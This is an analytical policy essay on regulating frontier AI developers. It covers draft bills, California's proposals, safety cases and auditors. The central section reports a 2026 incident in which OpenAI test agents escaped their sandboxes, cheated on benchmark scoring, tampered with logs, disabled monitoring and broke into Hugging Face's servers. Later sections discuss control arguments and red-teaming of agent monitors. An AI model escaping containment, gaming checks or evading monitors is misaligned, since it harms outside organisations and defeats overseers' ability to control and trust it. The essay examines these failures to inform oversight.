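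Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill includes duties like California's and would also let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt a model. The department could do this if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on AI risk.

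SB 53 uses the same two figures to define the disasters that a developer must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they would help determine when a court could halt a model, so they would form part of a limit. But the figures measure only how bad a disaster would be, and the draft's only standard for how likely it must be is the word "foreseeable". Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack next year that would kill 10,000 people, which is an expected toll of 100 deaths. A judge would stop the model if they took "foreseeable" to mean plausible, but not if they took it to mean probable.

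This proposal is closer to OSHA's general duty clause than to an exposure limit. The government would have to make a separate case about each model, presumably with evidence that the developer largely controls. It would also have to do so before the harm occurred, whereas OSHA brought its cases over the killer whale and the stabbing after a death.

### California's November report

In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside companies, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. He released the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its central idea, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state, not AI companies, should set baseline safety standards.

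This would stop each developer from choosing its own level of safety. The governor's announcement applies the standards to "all AI companies", but other accounts of the report mention only large frontier developers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says that licensed evaluators would check compliance and that companies would have to prove they comply. If a company failed to prove it, a court could bar further development until it did. An AI developer would then be in much the same position as an employer under Britain's general duty.

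The report does not include the standards, so nobody can yet tell whether they would set levels of protection or only prescribe better procedures. Wiblin notes that the report favourably cites draft standards from an organisation called Guidelight.

Developers would have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. That would give the state information about near misses, which it mostly doesn't get under SB 53.

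The state could also order a developer to shut down a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would stay in force in the meantime. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the model would keep running until a judge agreed to stop it. The difference matters most when the evidence is still unclear and the harm could come within days.

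No order can stop every copy of a model. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

None of the recommendations was law in early December 2026, and legislators were due to return to Sacramento on the 7th. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A special session could pass a law by simple majority that would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin considers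 the default far too slow because he thinks AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of developing their successors by summer 2027. That forecast is uncertain, but a developer's agents can attack other companies even if it is wrong.

### A cap on automated AI research

The report's most unusual proposal concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Companies would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

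A company that exceeded the cap would break the law no matter how good its safety programme was. No other number in these laws and bills sets a limit of this kind. The report gives no figure for it, and Becerra did not mention the cap when he welcomed the other main recommendations.

The state would first need a way to measure the share. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals. An auditor would then check them. Companies would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power each one used. If a fraction m of that computing power is mislabelled, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is:

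P = 1 − (1 − m)^30

If a company mislabels 10% of it, the chance is 96%, but this falls to 45% if the company mislabels 2%. The auditor must also recognise that the project is mislabelled, which may be harder. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of research that improves capabilities. They would count any work that improves them, even if it also improves safety. This broad definition would restrict some safety research, but a narrower one would let companies relabel their work.

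A cap on the share would also weaken over time, because companies keep adding computing power. If a company's total grows by a factor k each year and the cap cuts its research share from s₀ to s₁, the amount of research computing returns to its old level after:

t = ln(s₀ / s₁) / ln(k) years

Dean and Larsen illustrate their method with a cut in capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's computing power. They count all research that improves capabilities, whether people or AI systems carry it out, which is a broader category than California's. If total computing power triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal growth, this research would be using as much computing power as before the cut after about 13 months. A cap on the amount of computing power, rather than the share, would not weaken in this way, but it would restrict large companies much more than small ones.

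The 20% is only an example, and nobody has derived a safe level. To derive one, a regulator would have to know how the pace of AI progress changes with the computing power used for automated research, and how the danger changes with that pace. Quarterly reports could help with the first relationship if companies' shares varied enough. But there are only a few companies, each also changes many other things, and the pace is hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic. The second relationship depends on how quickly safety researchers, governments and other defenders can adapt, and there are no comparable data on that.

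The state could choose a level without claiming to know how much automated research is safe. It could freeze the share at its current value while it gathers evidence, or set a pace that independent evaluators can keep up with. A freeze would be easier to defend if it were temporary, because a company could fairly ask why this quarter's share should become a permanent rule.

The proposal starts with the reporting duty and holds the cap in reserve, which is sensible because reporting doesn't require agreement on a safe level. But a state that waits for an emergency may have to set the cap in a hurry, and its ability to enforce it would depend on how the legislature had worded the power. If the law required proof of a significant risk at the existing share and a measurable reduction under the cap, the state would have to meet the same standard of proof that OSHA failed to meet for its 428 limits,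 with far less data. If the law required only a reasonable judgement that the risk had become unacceptable, the state could act on weak evidence, but companies would have much less protection against an arbitrary cap.

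## Would a threshold or a programme duty have prevented the 2026 attacks by AI agents?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A capability threshold that applies at public release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of it. But the agents had already been escaping on a smaller scale for weeks, and a duty to stop and investigate those escapes would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

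### What OpenAI was testing

An *agent* is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that only a few employees used. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

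Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous requests, because it wanted to know the models' full abilities. The agents could still download approved software through an internal service that many tests shared.

ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules. They began leaving each other messages on the shared service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were from the unsolved 22%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

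### Two months of warning signs

The technical report gives this sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, an agent tries to reach the internet through the shared service and fails. Others start leaving messages there. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
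| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the service. A security alert leads staff to the run, and they advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy use crashes the service. Staff discover the intrusion, take the service offline, close the known gaps and resume testing. |
| 8–9 July | Agents find another flaw and reach the internet again. |
| 10–13 July | Agents collect exposed passwords and access keys, then break into Hugging Face. |
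| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the connection with Hugging Face. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to study the agents' behaviour. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, with 700 taking part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

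The agents were trying to get a high score, and OpenAI says they were looking for the answers online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a longer effort, in which the agents within four hours had a cheat that worked on every task and then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it, partly by tampering with logs. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he did not think OpenAI had meant any harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

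Hugging Face caught the attack, and OpenAI worked out days later that its own agents were responsible. California says in its lawsuit, discussed below, that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says that one of its own alerts led it to the evidence and that it then told Hugging Face. Even by OpenAI's account, nobody at the company noticed the attack while it was happening, and the alert that exposed it concerned a different intrusion.

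### Containment, monitoring and response

*Containment* failed because the sandboxes depended on one shared service that was connected to the outside. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, so OpenAI could hardly have fixed each one in advance. But it could have assumed that the service had some flaw, since agents had already got out through it in May. OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from these environments on 20 July and later removed the service from them. These changes were evidently feasible, though OpenAI does not say how much research they delayed.

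*Monitoring* partly worked. Alerts on 27 June and 5 July both led staff to real intrusions. But OpenAI did not routinely check its own agents' actions as it does for customers. When it later ran its product's automatic reviewer on a sample of the agents' work, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also had training records from before the attack showing that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, but it looked for this pattern only afterwards.

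OpenAI's approach was not unusual. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that evaluators including METR have told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or rely on written instructions to restrain them.

*Response* was the weakest part. On 27 June staff knew that agents in a cyberattack test were passing messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. After the crash, they seem to have treated the problem as a software fault rather than as evidence about the models. They closed the gaps, reported the flaw to the software's maker and restarted the tests within two days. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered.

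OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Hindsight is a fair defence for May, when a few odd messages might have looked harmless, but it is much less convincing for late June, when staff had already correctly identified what the agents were doing.

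Companies other than OpenAI have also lost control of their agents. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### Four rules compared

Which of these failures would a threshold or a process duty have corrected?

| Rule | Did it cover these tests? | In force in July 2026? | What it required or would have required | Would it have prevented the attack? |
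|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at public release | No | Yes, as company policy | Safeguards before release | No |
| Threshold for internal testing | Only if OpenAI judged that a model had reached it | Yes, as company policy | Stronger safeguards during development | Possibly, if applied before the test |
| Duty to follow a safety framework | As far as OpenAI's framework dealt with testing | Yes, under California's SB 53 | Whatever OpenAI had promised | Only if the promises were strong and OpenAI kept them |
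| Duty to report near misses | It would have covered the escapes in May and June | No | A prompt report and, ideally, an investigation | Possibly, if someone had acted on the report |

**A threshold at public release.** Release safeguards may work well where they apply. In OpenAI's early experiments, the set-up it uses for ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. But the research model was never going to be released, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the protections of its public version. A release threshold also gives a developer a reason to run this kind of test, which was itself the hazard, because the developer must find out what a model can do without safeguards.

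OpenAI's Critical level already applied during development, including internal testing, but the company did not place any model at that level until Astra in September. A threshold that depends on test results cannot protect anyone during the first test. The developer would have to apply it earlier, for instance when the previous model came close to the threshold or when the developer could no longer rule out that the new model had reached it. OpenAI did the latter with Astra, but only after the attack.

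Even an early trigger would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to adopt the right safeguards. Cutting the sandboxes off from the shared service would have closed the route the agents used, but more protection against outside thieves would not have.

SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says it was a mistake that it did not cover the attack. The law's duty to report incidents probably did not apply, because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. But OpenAI still had to keep any commitments in its framework about internal testing.

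The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has complied with SB 53. A watchdog group claimed the release broke the law, and OpenAI said it believed it had complied, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Five months later, the public still had no official answer about what OpenAI's framework required of it.

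**A duty to report near misses** could have required OpenAI to report before the attack, depending on the deadline and when the clock started. If the clock had started with the alert on 27 June, the 48-hour deadline that California's November report proposes would have required a report by 29 June, 12 days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. SB 53 allows 15 days, so its deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If the clock had started around 26 May, when a team first noticed the forbidden internet access, even the 15-day deadline would have passed a month before the attack.

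A report could have helped prevent the attacks only if someone had acted on it, and a state office might have filed it unread or lacked the expertise to understand it. The duty might have done more good inside OpenAI, because a company that must sign a report to the government has to tell its leaders what happened. OpenAI's leaders would then have learned about the message board, which some staff already knew about.

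Too many reports could also make the serious ones easier to miss. METR wants companies to log all such incidents but investigate only the worst in depth, preferably with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. Process Safety Management already requires something similar of chemical plants.

A stricter version would require a developer to stop a test as soon as an agent leaves its sandbox. Such a rule would have ended the run on 27 June. It is an action trigger, but it depends on an event rather than on a model's capability, so a developer could apply it without knowing how much capability is dangerous.

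Taking the service offline would not have been enough to prevent the attack. OpenAI did so on 5 July, and the agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart. A rule that let OpenAI resume after fixing the known flaw might have delayed the attack by only a few days. To prevent it, OpenAI would probably have had to find out why the agents kept trying to escape, or build a sandbox that contained the agents even when one part failed.

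### OpenAI had thresholds and a programme

OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though OpenAI had capability thresholds, security staff, monitoring tools and an incident procedure. A sceptic could conclude that the choice between thresholds and process duties hardly matters. Supporters of regulation reply that nobody independent was enforcing either.

The reply is mostly right about the facts. OpenAI rated its own models, designed its own sandboxes and decided whether a test should continue. California could seek a penalty if the company broke its framework, but SB 53 did not provide for routine inspections. Outside investigators arrived only after the attack. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of METR's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact what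 they wrote, though they say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

Enforcement would not necessarily have prevented the attack. An inspector would have had to visit in the 11 days between the alert and the second escape, learn about the message board and overrule the staff on call. The studies of workplace inspections found only modest effects, even though those inspections dealt with far more familiar hazards.

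Enforcement could more plausibly have changed the decision on 27 June. Stopping the run would have immediately lost OpenAI time and results, while letting it continue carried no obvious legal risk. A clear duty to stop would have given the people on call more reason to stop the run than to continue it. OpenAI now seems to want stronger rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed.

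### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. California has no general duty written for AI developers, so the state is trying to establish one through two older, much broader laws. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case.

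One claim is *public nuisance*, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with a connected computer at risk, and that this risk outweighs the tests' social value. The other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

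The California Attorney General brought neither claim under SB 53. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the two older laws. The state could still try to use SB 53 indirectly, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

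The case resembles OSHA's use of the general duty clause against SeaWorld. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored earlier escapes. It gives no figure for how likely an attack was. OpenAI could answer that nobody foresaw the particular flaws the agents used, but SeaWorld lost even though it could not have predicted when or how a whale would attack.

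The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure counts losses of control, which were not necessarily cyberattacks. It comes from OpenAI's own reports, and nobody has confirmed how many of the incidents affected outsiders. At least some did, if the complaint is right that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

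California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, but an order on how OpenAI may test its models would almost certainly matter more than the penalty. If that order included isolation, monitoring or a duty to stop, it would in effect be a process duty for one company.

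OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's detailed reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His point about other companies is a reasonable argument for an industry-wide law, but a weaker defence to these claims, because OpenAI should have expected a hazard that every laboratory knows about.

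The state may find it harder to prove a public nuisance. The July attack mainly harmed one company, so the court would have to count the risk to everyone else as part of the injury. The claim that OpenAI misled the public does not depend on how the court treats that risk, but it concerns what the company said about its safety programme, so OpenAI could avoid that kind of liability in future by saying less.

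The lawsuit could discourage openness in another way, because the state relies partly on what OpenAI has published. The complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OSHA similarly used Pepperidge Farm's safety records against it, and the company objected. Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce both problems, because the state would not have to rely on what a company chooses to disclose.

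## Who can check that a developer's safety programme works?

RAND's study of California's written safety programmes suggests that an employer can satisfy a process duty on paper without making anyone safer. An AI developer could likewise publish a long safety framework that its own engineers never read. A process duty is only worth having if someone with access to the company and a reason to be honest can judge what it does.

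### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

In some British industries, the company itself must give the regulator something to judge, in the form of a safety case. The *claim* states what is safe and for what use. The *evidence* is the test results, records and calculations, and the *argument* explains why that evidence supports the claim. A developer that wants to test how well its agents can hack might write:

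| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents in this test cannot damage computers outside the company |
| Argument | The sandbox has no route to the internet. If an agent found one anyway, a monitor would raise an alarm and staff would end the test in time |
| Evidence | Results of attempts to break out of the sandbox, the share of planted attacks that the monitor caught, and a timed shutdown drill |

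A reviewer can accept all of this evidence and still reject the argument, for instance because the alarm goes to someone with no authority to end the test. A checklist could easily miss that gap, because the company does have a sandbox, a monitor and a shutdown procedure.

Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, the night crew on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform's permit system should have prevented this, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that workers routinely disregarded the written procedure. A government inspector had visited the month before and missed clear faults.

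After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that each operator should have to show the regulator why its platform was safe. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator may not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted this written argument, called a safety case. HSE charges operators for this work but chooses its own inspectors. No fire on a British platform has killed as many people since, but such disasters are so rare that this is weak evidence that safety cases work.

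### How a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written most of the aircraft's safety case for a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented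 the crash.

Every auditing scheme risks repeating QinetiQ's failure. The ministry had appointed QinetiQ, so the firm did not depend on the manufacturer for the job, but it still did not do the checking. Its client wanted the task finished, and nobody asked what the firm had read.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She wanted them to assume instead that the system is dangerous and search for ways it could cause harm. She also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

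Defenders of safety cases reply that any company that assesses itself will be biased, and that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions to attack. Some have also changed the method to meet her objection. In *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, whoever writes a safety case lists the reasons to doubt each claim and must then remove them one by one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that people would think about what could go wrong.

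These replies show that a safety case can be honest, but Leveson's criticism still applies to a company that leaves out doubts it would rather not raise. Someone outside the company has to add them, so the reviewer's skill and motives matter at least as much as the safety case's format.

### Safety cases for AI models

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues made an early proposal to apply safety cases to AI. They thought developers could use safety cases for their own decisions about models, and governments could eventually require them. They also described how much work remained before a safety case could carry much weight in such a decision.

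In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. This would move the check to well before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, which supports his view.

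A safety case is harder to write for a general-purpose AI model than for an offshore platform, where engineers can inspect parts such as valves. Nobody can test the model on every task it might be given, and it may detect that it is being tested.

Statistics give an idea of how little a clean test record proves. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

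p ≈ 3/n

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests in which no agent tries to leave its sandbox. The true rate of escape attempts could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the company then gives its agents 100,000 such tasks a month, up to 100 escape attempts a month would be consistent with the test results. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model behaves the same way in both.

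Developers therefore need other kinds of evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024):

- **Inability.** The model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Capability tests with the safeguards off can support this, but a developer loses the argument once its model becomes capable enough. OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra and cyberattacks.
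- **Control.** The model might try, but the company's other safeguards would stop it. The best evidence comes from people who play the part of a hostile model and try to get past them.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause the harm but would not try to. Behavioural tests support this only weakly if the model can tell that it is in a test.
- **Deference.** Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge the model to be safe. Those systems then need a safety case of their own.

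Control is probably the most useful argument for current models because outsiders can test it without knowing what the model intends. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These exercises gave both companies specific faults to fix, but did not prove that the repaired systems were secure.

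A control argument usually combines several safeguards, and their failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If a sandbox fails once in 1,000 escape attempts and the monitor misses 1 in 100 escapes, 1 attempt in 100,000 should succeed unnoticed. But if the agents that get out can also switch off the monitor, the figure is closer to 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's agents have disabled monitoring, so a reviewer should not accept the 1-in-100,000 figure without evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

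### How much detail a framework needs

A reviewer can check a promise only if it is specific enough to tell whether the developer has broken it. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the first choices California must make. They expect those choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

If a framework promises that the developer "tests new models thoroughly and applies appropriate safeguards", an auditor could hardly ever find a breach. A more specific framework might promise that two outside teams will attack the filters for three weeks before release, and that the company will delay the release if either team gets answers to more than 1 in 100 dangerous requests. An auditor could then check the dates, the contracts and the results.

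More detailed frameworks have drawbacks, however. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 were a breach only because its policy had set a deadline, and a company with a vaguer policy would have had no breach to admit. Detailed frameworks can also commit a developer to tests that are obsolete by the next model, and they show attackers what to expect.

A reasonable minimum is that two competent auditors with the same records should agree on whether the developer kept its promise. The framework can meet this standard without specifying every test in advance, if it states what the developer must show and what result would make the developer stop. Even if the auditors agree, they would need a standard from outside the company to judge whether a failure rate such as 1 in 100 is acceptable.

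### Who is available to check

Several kinds of checker existed or were planned in late 2026. None of them has powers like HSE's over an oil platform:

| Checker | Who pays | Access | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal testing centre | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | Nothing by itself |
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Nothing, though state officials can read the report |
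| Verifiers and registered auditors under California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the client, which may be the developer | What the client allows | Nothing |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR, from its own funding | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Nothing, though METR can publish without approval |
| Licensed verifiers under California's November proposal | The developer | Testing from training through to deployment | Nothing directly, but a court or the state could act |

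Public funding makes government inspectors independent of the companies but can leave them dependent on politicians. The US federal centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring it more money.

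The federal government has more power in practice than the centre's formal authority suggests. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, describes how the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 under a testing scheme that was officially voluntary. The administration also appeared to have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Ball complained that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer needed to do to get approval. He has an interest in the matter, but his objection is sound, because a regulator that can stop a model without a stated standard has no clear reason ever to approve one.

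In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that government review is not meaningful oversight if it has no consequences. She also notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, which makes it hard for any government to hire people who could challenge a developer's argument.

Illinois will require annual audits by outside auditors, who must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The developer must publish a summary, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can obtain the full report.

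These auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for AI. In a letter opposing California's registry bill, AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", according to the committee's analysis. These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but they were right that an auditor's signature means little until auditors have agreed on methods and have something to lose if they get an audit wrong.

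California tried to build a profession of AI auditors with two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the *independent verification organisation*.

As SB 813 stood in June 2026, a seven-member commission would write two kinds of standard. The first would be for checking whether an AI system complied with state law. The second would be for checking whether it went well beyond the minimum, including whether its level of risk was appropriate given the likelihood and severity of harm. An ordinary compliance audit leaves out this second check. But using the second kind of standard would be voluntary, and a developer would not be liable just for failing to meet it.

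The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to write standards for every use of AI, from hospitals to banks. The committee suggested that working groups could draft the standards instead. Working groups would add expertise, but they would not fix the lack of evidence about how much risk remains in a model.

The state also has to find verifiers. Newsom's September order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to finish the main work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

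**Evaluators inside companies.** Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

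Some evaluators get less favourable terms than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will have less access than METR.

An auditor with this kind of access can test a developer's argument in ways that an auditor who sees only the public report cannot. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read an unredacted copy and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 report when METR reviewed the report's argument about automated research, and METR (2026) published an updated review to cover the changes.

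METR still worked from evidence produced or selected by Anthropic. An evaluator who works at the developer's offices can find more herself, especially if employees talk to her freely. She also becomes a target for attack. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom banking regulators place in the largest banks. The arrangement is weaker than this comparison suggests, because a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot ask them to leave, and the regulator that employs them can punish the bank.

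### Soft pressure

A company that chooses its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. The firm ignored signs of fraud. The paper adds that an assessor may also own shares in a developer or hope for a job there.

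According to its *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its evaluation work, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Not taking payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need the developers' money.

Auditors need the laboratories' cooperation. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the companies will keep working with them. This is a damaging admission about voluntary access because METR is one of the evaluators with the best terms. An auditor can feel this pressure without being threatened, and readers of the finished report cannot tell which criticisms were left out.

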